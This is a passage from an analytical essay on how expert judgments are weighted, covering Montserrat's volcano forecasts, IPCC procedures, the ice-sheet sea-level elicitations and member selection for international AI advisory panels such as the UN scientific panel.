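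Seventy-five of the 110 forecasts concerned events that could kill people, and 83% of these had positive skill. That is encouraging, but skill was measured against an "uninformed" forecast that Aspinall and Wadge do not specify. If that forecast gave every event a 50% chance, anyone who always said 20% would have beaten it whenever an event did not happen, and most dangerous events do not happen in a given year.

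Other evidence is more persuasive. By 2014 no event had surprised the scientists or exceeded the scenarios in size or intensity, and the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Several later flows travelled farther towards the populated areas, and Aspinall and Wadge think they could easily have injured or killed people if officials had not updated the access restrictions.

This is evidence for the whole arrangement of monitoring, advice and exclusion zones. It is little evidence for or against performance weights, because neither Aspinall nor Aspinall and Wadge report what equal weights would have given on Montserrat. The same scientists might have done just as well with equal weights. The comparison would have been easy, since the analysts had every answer, and the 110 forecasts with known outcomes would have been a much better test than the 1995 calibration questions. Those forecasts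 could also have served as new calibration questions, but Aspinall and Wadge report scores only for the group.

A later exercise on the French island of La Réunion included the comparison from the start. Tadini, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios*, asked 28 experts from nine countries about an imaginary eruption in a populated part of Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano that usually erupts inside an uninhabited crater area, and combined the answers both with equal weights and with the Classical Model. The experts answered by video link on 13 April 2021, and the organisers presented the results two days later. EPA's estimate of several years for a rigorous study evidently doesn't apply when the questions and panel are ready in advance, which is useful for AI because the field changes quickly.

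The exercise also shows how a long record can fail to help. The local observatory opened in 1979, and by April 2021 it had recorded 81 eruptions inside the crater area and two outside it. Good calibration questions about the 81 would be easy to write, but the experts had to forecast lava flowing towards houses, where the vents, slopes and amounts of lava were very different. An AI panel has plenty of data on ordinary software failures, but there would be the same doubt about whether experts who score well on those can also forecast catastrophic ones.

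### How scientists took to being scored

Aspinall reports that all the volcanologists involved on Montserrat received the procedure favourably. In the same chapter he says that some volcanologists are reluctant to adopt it, especially in an emergency, because many scientists are not used to treating a probability as a statement of personal belief. Both statements can be true if the reluctant volcanologists were mostly elsewhere, but the Montserrat team probably had some reservations, since it found the weights tolerable only after they were compressed.

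Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo (2012), who had no stake in the procedure, surveyed volcanologists around the world and studied the Montserrat elicitations in detail for *The use of belief-based probabilistic methods in volcanology*. Many volcanologists were open to such methods, but concerns remained. These resembled an older dispute in earthquake science, where some engineers distrust probabilities that rest on expert opinion and prefer to plan for a defined worst event. Changing the weights would not answer that objection, because it applies just as much to an equally weighted average.

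The economist Robin Hanson criticised the Montserrat scientists on the blog Overcoming Bias. He suspected that weighting votes by test scores appealed to them because it looked scientific, and he thought betting markets might forecast better. He also complained that neither scientists nor their clients were eager to pay for trials that could settle the matter. This complaint has some force on Montserrat, where nobody published even the cheapest trial, a comparison with equal weights.

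Local staff had the most to gain from being scored. The observatory's technicians lived with the eruption and often knew it better than visiting scientists, and Aspinall thinks an ordinary hierarchy would have ignored their views and those of junior scientists. Under the Classical Model, a technician could outweigh a professor by judging uncertainty well, but could also end up with a tiny fraction of the professor's weight after doing badly on a handful of questions about worldwide death tolls and evacuation costs. Everyone took part, but Aspinall doesn't report how the weights were split between local and visiting staff, so it isn't clear how much influence the technicians had.

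He also argues that the procedure protected the scientists' candour, because they gave their estimates semi-confidentially and officials received a single combined judgment. During other eruptions, he writes, "self-promoting, opinionated, publicity-hungry" experts had led authorities into dangerous decisions. If the combined answer looked absurd, the analysts could trace the inconsistency and discuss it. They also kept a record that an auditor could check.

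The public often trusts volcanologists a great deal, and residents who hear one figure from a whole group may conclude that the group is sure of it. The early event trees for the public left out the ranges around each probability because Aspinall thought they would confuse people. The committee's later full reports included the technical analysis, so a determined reader could find the uncertainty. The scientists' scores gave them no special authority on whether a given risk was acceptable. Aspinall and Wadge describe a constant tension between people who were willing to accept more danger and a society that wanted to avoid deaths.

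Court cases have given experts another reason to prefer confidentiality. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over advice they gave shortly before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila in 2009. Appeal judges later cleared the scientists. In the University of Auckland's *So hard to know when volcanoes will blow* (2021), the volcanologist Jan Lindsay expected the same arguments over scientists' responsibilities to return with a New Zealand trial over the deadly 2019 eruption of Whakaari. The L'Aquila case doesn't show how many experts now refuse to put their names to a forecast, but years under a manslaughter charge are a serious ordeal even for someone who is eventually cleared. Performance weights could increase experts' legal risk. If a panel publishes its members' names and weights, and one member holds nearly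 all the weight, a prosecutor would know whose judgment the advice rested on.

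## Negotiated assessment and weighted ice-sheet estimates at the IPCC

On Montserrat, scientists' test scores determined how much weight their judgments received. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has advised governments since 1988 without scoring its authors or giving them numerical weights. A scientist's influence there depends on whether the IPCC picks them as an author, how they fare in argument with co-authors and reviewers, and what governments will accept in the final summary. Outside researchers did use performance weights to estimate how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea level, one of the IPCC's hardest questions, and the IPCC then had to decide what to do with their results.

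### Choosing the authors

The IPCC's member governments elect a Bureau of 34 scientists from all regions, who oversee three working groups on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. IPCC authors review published research and judge how reliable it is, but the IPCC does no research itself.

Governments and observer organisations, such as scientific societies, nominate experts. The Bureau members of each working group choose from those lists, but may also choose people whom nobody nominated. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), an author team should cover the range of scientific views and include people from developing and developed countries, newcomers and veterans of earlier reports, and both men and women. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write parts of it,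 and review editors guide the team in responding to reviewers' comments.

In August 2025, the IPCC chose 664 people from 111 countries for its seventh assessment, after receiving 3,771 nominations. About five in six nominees therefore have no say as authors, which is a far more drastic weighting than any later in the process. The Bureau tells governments how well balanced the teams are, but it doesn't explain why it passed over a particular person, and nobody checks whether candidates' past predictions came true.

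Observer organisations can also nominate experts, so a government can't easily keep its country's scientists out. When the US government stayed away from the IPCC's work in 2025, a group of American universities nominated American experts through the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society.

### Review and approval

Experts review the first draft of each report, and anyone can register as a reviewer by declaring relevant expertise. The authors revise the text and send the second draft to experts and governments. They have to respond to the comments in writing, and the IPCC eventually publishes the comments and responses. The public can therefore read the reasons of a reviewer who disagrees with everybody else, which would be missing if a panel reported only an average.

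Governments accept the chapters as a whole without editing them, but they approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, at a meeting that usually lasts about a week. Delegations try to reach consensus on every sentence, while the authors, who are also in the room, make sure the wording stays consistent with the chapters.

A determined delegation can therefore get a sentence cut or made vaguer, but can't easily make the summary contradict the underlying science. Robert Stavins, an economist who coordinated the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report on cutting emissions, complained afterwards that governments had insisted on deleting almost three quarters of the summary's text on his subject. The chapter itself, which few people read, remained intact.

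In Cooke and Goossens's terms, approval is political consensus with countries as the stakeholder groups, except that the countries have an equal say over wording rather than probabilities. This gives the findings legitimacy, since a government that has agreed to every line can't easily disown them later. But an outsider can't tell how much any author, reviewer or delegation influenced a sentence.

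### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC expresses uncertainty in two sets of standard terms, defined in a 2010 guidance note for its authors. *Confidence* describes how well founded a finding is. The author team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. It then picks one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Findings with robust evidence and high agreement get the highest levels.

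The IPCC's confidence levels no longer represent probabilities. Under the older guidance for the fourth assessment, reprinted in EPA's *IPCC Principles and Procedures* (2016), "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

*Likelihood* does express a probability, and authors may use it where they can quantify the uncertainty:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
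| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories are wide and overlap. If the government in the 10% rule example heard that serious harm from AI was "unlikely", it could not tell whether the rule applied, since both 5% and 30% fit the word. Such categories make it easier for the authors to agree but harder for whoever has to act on the assessment to decide.

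A "likely range" has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. In the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, the authors took the range that covered 90% of the climate models' results for future warming and called it only "likely", because they thought the models might leave out some uncertainty. They made this expert judgment by discussion, and it had a large effect on the report.

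The 2010 note warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion, which is how an expert elicitation begins. But authors don't have to do this, and the IPCC doesn't ask them to publish what they wrote. If a team reports medium confidence, readers can't tell whether all 15 members thought so or were split between high and low.

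### The 2010 review

The fourth assessment, in 2007, contained a false statement that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. In March 2010, after the mistake became a scandal, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had created to advise international organisations, to review how the IPCC worked.

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the IPCC process successful overall but found serious weaknesses. Reviewers had questioned the glacier statement, but IPCC authors did not address their comments properly. Drafts of the fourth assessment drew some 90,000 comments, so authors struggled to give the important ones enough attention. The criteria for choosing authors were not transparent enough, which could make people suspect bias.

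The InterAcademy Council's criticism of the uncertainty language is the most relevant to weights. Authors in the working group on impacts had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them, and in others so vague that they were almost impossible to disprove. The vague statements would have failed EPA's clairvoyant test. The Council wanted authors to use probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and to state where each probability came from. It also recommended formal expert elicitation for key results, where practical.

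Most of the procedural advice took effect. In Kampala in November 2011, governments adopted new rules on reviewing drafts, approval sessions and choosing participants for expert meetings (IPCC 2011). In June 2012 they made further decisions on management and conflicts of interest, which in the IPCC's view completed the reforms. The advice on elicitation had much less effect. The 2010 guidance lists experts' elicited views as one possible basis for a likelihood, but neither the guidance nor the procedures require anyone to elicit them.

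### Disputes in the seventh assessment

Procedural disputes in the current cycle are mostly about timing. Many governments want the three main reports published in time for 2028, when countries will next review progress under the Paris climate agreement. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, have argued for a later date, saying in part that a tight schedule makes it harder for scientists in poorer countries to contribute. Delegates did not agree on a schedule at several meetings, including one in Lima in October 2025, even though the authors had already been named and were about to start writing.

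A dispute about dates affects whose judgment counts, because the deadline for new literature determines which studies the authors may assess. If a panel needs every government's agreement, a dispute over its calendar can also delay it by a year or more, which would be a serious problem for a body that assesses AI.

The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC. American scientists can still serve as authors, but the government of the country with the largest historical emissions will no longer help approve the summaries line by line.

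### Thirteen experts and four calibration questions

The fourth assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of this century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the ocean, the possibility that worried glaciologists most. According to Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and long-standing IPCC author interviewed by Kelly (2016) in *New tool puts a consistent value on experts' uncertainty on climate change*, IPCC authors discussed Antarctica largely in private and decided that the models were too uncertain to give a figure, without following a traceable procedure to reach that decision.

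Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist at the University of Bristol, and Willy Aspinall, who had run the Montserrat elicitations, tried a formal method instead. They invited 26 leading specialists, 13 of whom completed the same survey in both 2010 and 2012 (Bamber and Aspinall 2013, *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*). The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% values for how fast Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each be raising sea level in 2100. Bamber and Aspinall pooled the answers with equal weights and with the Classical Model's performance weights, which they used for their main results.

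They had only four calibration questions and acknowledge that more would have been better. Under Cooke's formula, an expert whose ranges miss two of four answers, one on each side, can still get an accuracy score of 0.25 out of a possible 0.84. On ten questions, an expert who misses half the time scores 0.014. Four questions are enough to identify an expert who is wildly wrong, but not much more.

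The pooled median was a rise of 5.4 mm a year in 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 17.6 mm. To get the total rise, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would increase linearly from 0.9 mm a year in the past decade. The median rate then averages about 3.2 mm a year over 90 years, for a total of 29 cm from the ice sheets alone, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. These figures were well above those of the fourth assessment.

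The weights made a large difference when the experts judged whether the recent acceleration of ice loss was a long-term trend or natural variation that might reverse. With equal weights, the mean probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both surveys. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. Bamber and Aspinall conclude that the experts didn't know, which seems right. But to a government that had seen only the 2010 figures, equal weights would have suggested that a long-term trend was more likely than not, and performance weights would have suggested the opposite.

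### An argument over the same answers

De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the data in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* and objected that the pooled result hid strong disagreement among the experts, above all about the worst case. For both Antarctic ice sheets, the performance-weighted 95% values lay outside the middle half of the experts' own answers, because a few people with very high estimates had happened to earn high weights.

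De Vries and van de Wal also showed how much the result depended on the analysts' choices. Bamber and Aspinall had fitted a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, to the pooled values for each ice sheet. In de Vries and van de Wal's version, the curve needs a minimum value, which no expert had supplied. Depending on the minimum chosen, the same expert answers could give a 95% value for the total rise anywhere from about 70 to 120 cm.

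Their alternative weighted all 13 experts equally. For each point on the distribution, it reported how widely the experts' estimates spread around the middle one. The median rise was 35 cm, slightly higher than Bamber and Aspinall's, but the 95th percentile fell from 84 to 53 cm, with half of the experts' estimates for it between 38 and 77 cm.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that De Vries and van de Wal had mistakenly thought the weights reflected how the experts rated their own expertise. The survey had asked for such ratings, but the analysts had not used them. Bamber and colleagues' stronger point was that the alternative amounted to averaging the experts' percentiles, the method that had failed an accuracy test on more than half of 33 panels, and on nine of them even at the 0.1% level. They added that climate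 scientists already give less weight to climate models that reproduce the past badly, so it was unclear why experts should be treated differently.

In *Response to commentary*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) conceded that "consensus distribution" had been a poor name and said they did not question the Classical Model itself. But they stood by several complaints that the reply had not answered. Nobody had asked the experts for the total rise by 2100, which would have been an easy check on the analysts' assumptions. Only five of the 13 experts had more than a negligible weight, which the article had not discussed. And they could not reproduce even the equal-weight averages from the published tables.

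Both sides were partly right. The Dutch method is a bad way to combine distributions, and its 53 cm is probably too low for a 95% value. But a result that two competent outsiders can't reproduce doesn't satisfy scrutability, the first of Cooke's four principles. Much of the dispute over the 95% value came from the step between the question the experts answered and the one policymakers cared about, and it had little to do with whether to weight experts equally.

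### Two workshops and 16 questions

The next study fixed several of these problems. In early 2018, Bamber and Aspinall worked with Oppenheimer, Cooke and the sea-level researcher Robert Kopp to hold two-day workshops in Washington and near London. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes how 22 experts discussed the questions together and then answered them privately. They estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for each ice sheet, under warming of 2°C and of 5°C by 2100. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, though few did.

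The organisers chose people for their recent publications and projects, and tried to balance age, gender and specialism. Nine others had declined or could not come. There were 16 calibration questions this time. The organisers sent out an example from the earlier study in advance, which asked for the average gain or loss of ice on Iceland's nine main glaciers in 2009–10.

Experts also had to say how the processes were linked. For example, if melting were unrelated to the flow of ice from Greenland, it would still have a 5% chance of exceeding an expert's 95% value when ice flow exceeded its own. An expert who thinks that extreme warmth drives both would give a much higher figure. Livermore's earthquake study had treated linked quantities as independent, which made its estimates too high. Here the same mistake would have made the extremes too low, and including the links raised the estimates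 by roughly 15%.

One expert at each workshop had misread part of the questionnaire, so the analysts dropped those experts' answers. Four experts had counted all the ice that would flow into the sea as raising sea level. But where an ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, seawater replaces some of the lost ice, and only the rest raises the sea. One of these four had a large weight, and the analysts corrected that person's figures using an ice-sheet model. Performance weights can give one expert so much influence that a single misunderstanding distorts the whole result.

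### What the weights did to sea level

Only eight of the 20 scored experts had a statistical accuracy score above 0.01. The optimised cutoff would have given all the weight to two people, both from the Washington workshop. The organisers lowered the cutoff to 0.01, which let in six experts from Washington and two from London, and they say they did so because they wanted both workshops represented. The combined score under the Classical Model fell only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480. The two top scorers still held 58% of the weight, and the two from London shared 12%.

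The method, which was meant to consider only performance, therefore ended up with a small allowance for geography. This seems sensible if the parties agree on it beforehand.

In the study's supplement, Bamber and colleagues give the results for several weightings:

| Who counts | Links between processes | Rise by 2100 with 2°C, median and 90% range | Rise by 2100 with 5°C, median and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
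| All 20, equal weights | Ignored | 31 cm (−2 to 78) | 81 cm (12 to 177) |
| Best two, performance weights | Ignored | 24 cm (−3 to 64) | 51 cm (1 to 130) |
| Best eight, equal weights | Included | 17 cm (−5 to 75) | 46 cm (−1 to 179) |
| Best eight, performance weights | Included | 18 cm (−5 to 73) | 43 cm (−1 to 170) |

These figures leave out about 8 cm for ice loss continuing at the rate of 2000–2010. The first two rows can be compared with each other, as can the last two, but the two pairs rest on different assumptions. Weighting the best eight experts equally or unequally made little difference. Going from all 20 experts to the best two cut the median at 5°C from 81 to 51 cm. The experts with low scores expected more melting, so leaving them out lowered the forecast. In the 2013 study, by contrast, some of the experts with the most alarming worst-case estimates had higher weights.

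The organisers had a good reason to trust the high scorers. On the 16 calibration questions, the performance-weighted combination of eight experts had an accuracy score of 0.63, while the equal-weight combination of all 20 scored 0.13 and had wider ranges. But these are in-sample scores, and 0.13 is well above the usual rejection level of 0.05. By Cooke and Goossens's standard for accepting equal weights, the organisers could also have defended the equal-weight median, which was about 30 cm higher.

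When Bamber and colleagues left out one expert or one calibration question at a time, the result changed little compared with the differences among the experts. This is reassuring about the combination of eight experts but not about the optimised weights, which shifted from one expert to another when Cooke and others left out three questions at a time.

The briefing sent to the experts beforehand was a weak point because it included figures from a trial with nine experts, in which the mean rise for 3°C was 61.5 cm with equal weights and 33.5 cm with performance weights. People tend to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, and it isn't possible to tell how much these figures affected the answers.

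With the baseline ice loss included, the ice sheets add 26 cm by 2100 in the 2°C case, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm, and 51 cm in the 5°C case, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Adding mountain glaciers, water stored on land and the expansion of warmer seawater brings the median total at 5°C to 111 cm, with a 90% range of 62 to 238 cm. Bamber and colleagues conclude that coastal planners should consider a rise of more than 2 metres this century. For the fifth assessment's highest emissions scenario, their likely range for the ice sheets reached 94 cm, compared with 35 cm in the IPCC's own assessment.

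The uncertainty had grown since 2013, even though the science had improved, because researchers had discovered more ways ice sheets might collapse. On Greenland, 18 of the 22 experts now attributed the recent speeding up of ice loss largely or entirely to outside causes such as warming, but they remained evenly split on West Antarctica. For Greenland, the later judgments therefore fit the equal-weight answer of 2010, which leaned slightly towards a lasting trend, better than the performance-weighted one. The later majority could be wrong too, so this is only a small point in favour of equal weights.

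### A separate range in the sixth assessment

The physical science working group had to decide what to do with the study in its part of the sixth assessment, published in 2021. Its main projection for a very high emissions scenario was a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100. This range covers only processes that the group felt able to project with at least medium confidence, mostly using ice-sheet models.

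Alongside it, the IPCC published a low-confidence projection that also drew on the 2019 elicitation and on a model of collapsing ice cliffs. Its range for the same scenario was 63 to 160 cm, with a 95th percentile of 230 cm. The summary that governments approved line by line states that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out", because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. A dashed line on its sea-level graph marks this possibility.

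The IPCC combined the elicitation and the models in a *probability box*, an envelope around several distributions that takes its lower edge from the lowest and its upper edge from the highest. This avoided giving each a weight, which averaging would have required. With this method, a single pessimistic source can stretch the range upwards but can't move the main projection.

There were good reasons to keep the study apart. The experts' ranges mixed well-understood melting with processes that nobody has seen at full scale, such as the runaway collapse of tall ice cliffs, and a reader can't separate the two because each percentile combines them. Models of ice cliffs disagreed about how fast, or whether, that collapse would happen. The elicitation was also a single study, and its experts had read the same disputed papers. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*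 (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) later traced which processes the experts thought mattered most, which were surface melting in Greenland and, in Antarctica, the loss of floating ice shelves that hold back the glaciers behind them. This helps, but it came out after the sixth assessment's sea-level chapter.

The arrangement can still mislead readers. A town that reads only the main range will plan for about a metre. "Low confidence" means that the authors didn't trust anyone's estimate of the probability, including a reassuringly low one, but it is easy to misread as "low probability".

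The IPCC also adopted the elicitation's weights along with its results. The published distribution gave 12 of the 20 scored experts no weight, and no government or Bureau member had agreed to that. Kopp was a co-author of the elicitation and a lead author of the IPCC's sea-level chapter. Such overlap is common at the IPCC, which recruits people because they have published on the subject, but it meant he was helping to assess his own method.

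### Should the IPCC elicit its own experts?

Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke (2016), in *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change*, argue that the IPCC can't avoid expert judgment and can only choose whether to make it reproducible and transparent. Judgment goes into building the models and into deciding how much to trust them. The three recommend formal methods for combining expert judgment with models, and apply one, *probabilistic inversion*, to Antarctic ice loss. The analyst runs a model many times with different settings, then weights the runs so that together they match the experts' percentiles. If the experts see a 5% chance of more than half a metre, for example, the runs above half a metre together get 5% of the weight. The weighted runs reflect both the model's physics and the experts' doubts about the model.

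Supporters also point out that refusing to give a number has consequences. Sander van der Linden, a researcher on public policy, told Kelly that people who saw the IPCC decline to estimate Antarctic ice loss in 2007 might have concluded that the problem was small. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, objects to the phrase "deep uncertainty", which he thinks people often use as an excuse for not quantifying anything. He traces the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who, as Cooke reads him, meant only subjective probability and hoped that science would learn to measure it. The IPCC's 2021 summary used the phrase to explain its treatment of the ice sheets, but it also gave figures.

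The best argument against performance-based weights is that calibration questions can't test what matters most here. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* accepts elicitation where analysts can check experts against known data, but warns that this is hard for phenomena nobody has observed. A glaciologist who knows last decade's ice loss in Iceland may have no special insight into whether the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse. Experts on AI catastrophe are probably in a worse position, since glaciologists at least have evidence of how ice sheets behaved in past warm periods.

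The analyst's choices have the largest effect on the tails, which planners care about most. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* applied the technique that Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke recommend and found that Antarctica's projected contribution depended considerably on how the analyst turned the experts' answers into a distribution. Analysts who use formal methods still have to make such choices, though the methods make them visible.

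Performance weighting also faces practical obstacles. Claudia Tebaldi, a climate scientist who liked the 2016 proposal but had no part in it, told Kelly that the IPCC and its author groups would need collaborators with the right skills. She thought individual research groups might adopt the method first and that it could then spread to the assessments. Performance weights would also undo much of the IPCC's balancing. The Bureau might choose a team from many countries and find that two members from the same country held all the weight, as would have happened with the optimised cutoff in 2018.

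Equal-weight or discussion-based elicitation avoids that problem, and the IPCC has moved in this direction. Its diagrams of how risks grow with temperature have always relied on authors' judgment, and recent special reports introduced formal protocols for eliciting the thresholds at which a risk becomes moderate, high or very high.

The division of labour used for the ice sheets is probably a better way to apply performance weights than scoring an assessment's own authors. Outside researchers ran the elicitation and published the weights, critics attacked the method in journals, and IPCC authors then decided how far to rely on the result. The IPCC never had to endorse the weights, and no delegation had to accept that its country's experts had scored badly. But it took 14 years to get from the gap in the fourth assessment to the low-confidence range in the sixth, and a panel on AI would need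 a much faster process.

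## How international AI panels choose their experts

An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Governments that want advice on AI can't wait that long, and they now have three faster international sources of advice. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, published a preliminary report in July 2026, four months after it first met. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, came out in 2025 and 2026. The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

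None of the three panels was designed to score its members or pool their probabilities, so the main weighting decision for each is the choice of members. The selection rules differ considerably among the three and from the IPCC's.

| | UN panel | Safety Report's advisory panel | EU scientific panel | IPCC author teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts names forward | Experts apply; governments may nominate | 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Experts apply | Governments and observer organisations |
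| Who chooses | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names; the General Assembly appoints them | Each government or organisation picks its own nominee | The European Commission | The Bureau members of each working group |
| Limit per country | Two members | One nominee | Three members | Regional balance, no fixed number |
| Who controls the text | The members | The chair, with advice from the nominees | The panel advises; the AI Office decides | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line |

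### How governments gave up control of the UN panel's text

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and then spent almost a year negotiating over who would control it. An early outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed a selection committee to oversee open nominations. The G77, which negotiates for 134 developing countries, strongly rejected the committee and wanted member states to elect the experts on the panel's bureau. In another statement, the G77 asked for a structure like the IPCC's, with a plenary of government representatives.

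Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented the developing countries in these talks and so isn't neutral, but the successive drafts fit this account.

Under the first full draft, from March 2025, the UN Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The next draft gave governments a larger role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's work, give it input and elect ten members of the committee that appointed the experts.

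The early June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) no longer included a plenary. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a closed list of 40 people and the Assembly would appoint them. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the G77 and China then announced they could not support the text and insisted that member states should come first in governing AI. The next version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limited each nationality to two seats, barred UN employees from the panel and let the Assembly hear from the panel twice a year instead of once. It also required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the earlier draft had only encouraged.

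The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. The final text added a limit of two panel members from any one employer. Developing countries had asked for a say over the panel's work but mostly got membership quotas.

Governments vote on the members of the UN panel but can't change its text. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments leave the choice of authors to an elected Bureau and then argue over every line of the summary.

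Governments keep some leverage over the panel, even though no delegate can delete a sentence from its reports. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that begins in September 2027, about halfway through the members' three-year terms. Because the panel needs a majority's support to continue, it has some reason not to offend that majority.

### The missing rules of procedure

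The resolution lists what the panel must produce but gives almost no guidance on how to produce it. According to Oweke, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of member states decides how authors prepare reports, handle conflicts of interest and reach decisions. The UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out these procedures themselves while also writing an annual report.

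The Assembly did not specify how many of the 40 members must accept a sentence before it is included, whether a member who disagrees may attach a note, who reviews drafts, or when a member with a conflict of interest must step aside. All of these rules affect how much influence each member has. A co-chair who can decide that the group has reached consensus may have more influence than any weighting formula would give.

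The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a more explicit design during the negotiations. The report would include notes of dissenting opinions, and an advisory council could amend its language if two thirds approved each change. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and by two thirds if not. Unlike at the IPCC, a few governments could not have held up the text. A large majority could have rewritten the scientists' words, but the dissenting notes would have shown readers who disagreed and about what.

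### Forty members out of 2,600 applicants

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the UN's open call in autumn 2025. About one in 65 got a seat, compared with about one in six nominees for the IPCC's current assessment. The Inquirer reported that the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its education and science agency (UNESCO) and its technology office reviewed the applications. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, so the Assembly had no other candidates to choose from.

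The United States requested a recorded vote on appointments to the UN's scientific panel on AI, though appointments of this kind often pass without one. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 countries did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Ukraine had raised a conflict-of-interest concern about the Russian candidate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

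The American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, and warned that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. The first complaint has some merit. The UN published its criteria (expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance between regions and sexes) but didn't explain why it picked one applicant over another. The three organisations that screened the applicants also supply staff to the panel's secretariat. Still, the IPCC doesn't explain its individual choices either. The membership offers less support for the second complaint, since China and the United States each have two seats. The two Americans kept their places although their government had voted against the list, because members don't represent governments.

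The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States and China account for 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Their nationals hold 10% of the panel's seats. Nineteen members are women. According to the same report, 88% of leading AI researchers are men, so a panel with the same proportions would have about five women.

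These figures show that the panel isn't a census in Cooke and Goossens's sense. Its designers wanted to balance groups with a stake in AI, many of which have little part in building it. They never meant it to be a sample of AI researchers, and it would be a badly distorted one.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* objected that the limit of two experts per nationality or employer might keep out world-class talent. With 2,600 applicants, the limit probably did little harm in most subjects, but it could leave the panel short of people who know how the largest models are trained. Only a handful of organisations have trained one, and most people who know the details work for them.

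### What forty people can sign

The panel had about three months to write its report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It says it will consult outside experts more widely later, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The IPCC, by contrast, puts two drafts through outside review and publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

The members "affirm their broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, and none of them has to endorse every point. This wording accurately describes how large groups write reports, but it also lets any member privately disown any sentence. A minister who reads a warning can't find out whether all 40 members believe it or only 25.

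The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This wording makes agreement easier because it gives no probability. The three experts in the example of the 10% rule, who put the probability of serious harm at 1%, 5% and 40%, could all accept that sentence, but it would not help the government decide whether to require safety tests.

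Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) assess the panel's report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. One of their main criticisms is that the panel smoothed over disagreement, although the report says the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority views, to set out competing positions with the basis for each, and to adopt standard terms for confidence and uncertainty, as the IPCC has.

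The panel lists seven subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, and how far AI helps non-state groups develop biological weapons. But the list doesn't show whether all the members are unsure about a subject, or whether half are sure of one answer and half are sure of the opposite.

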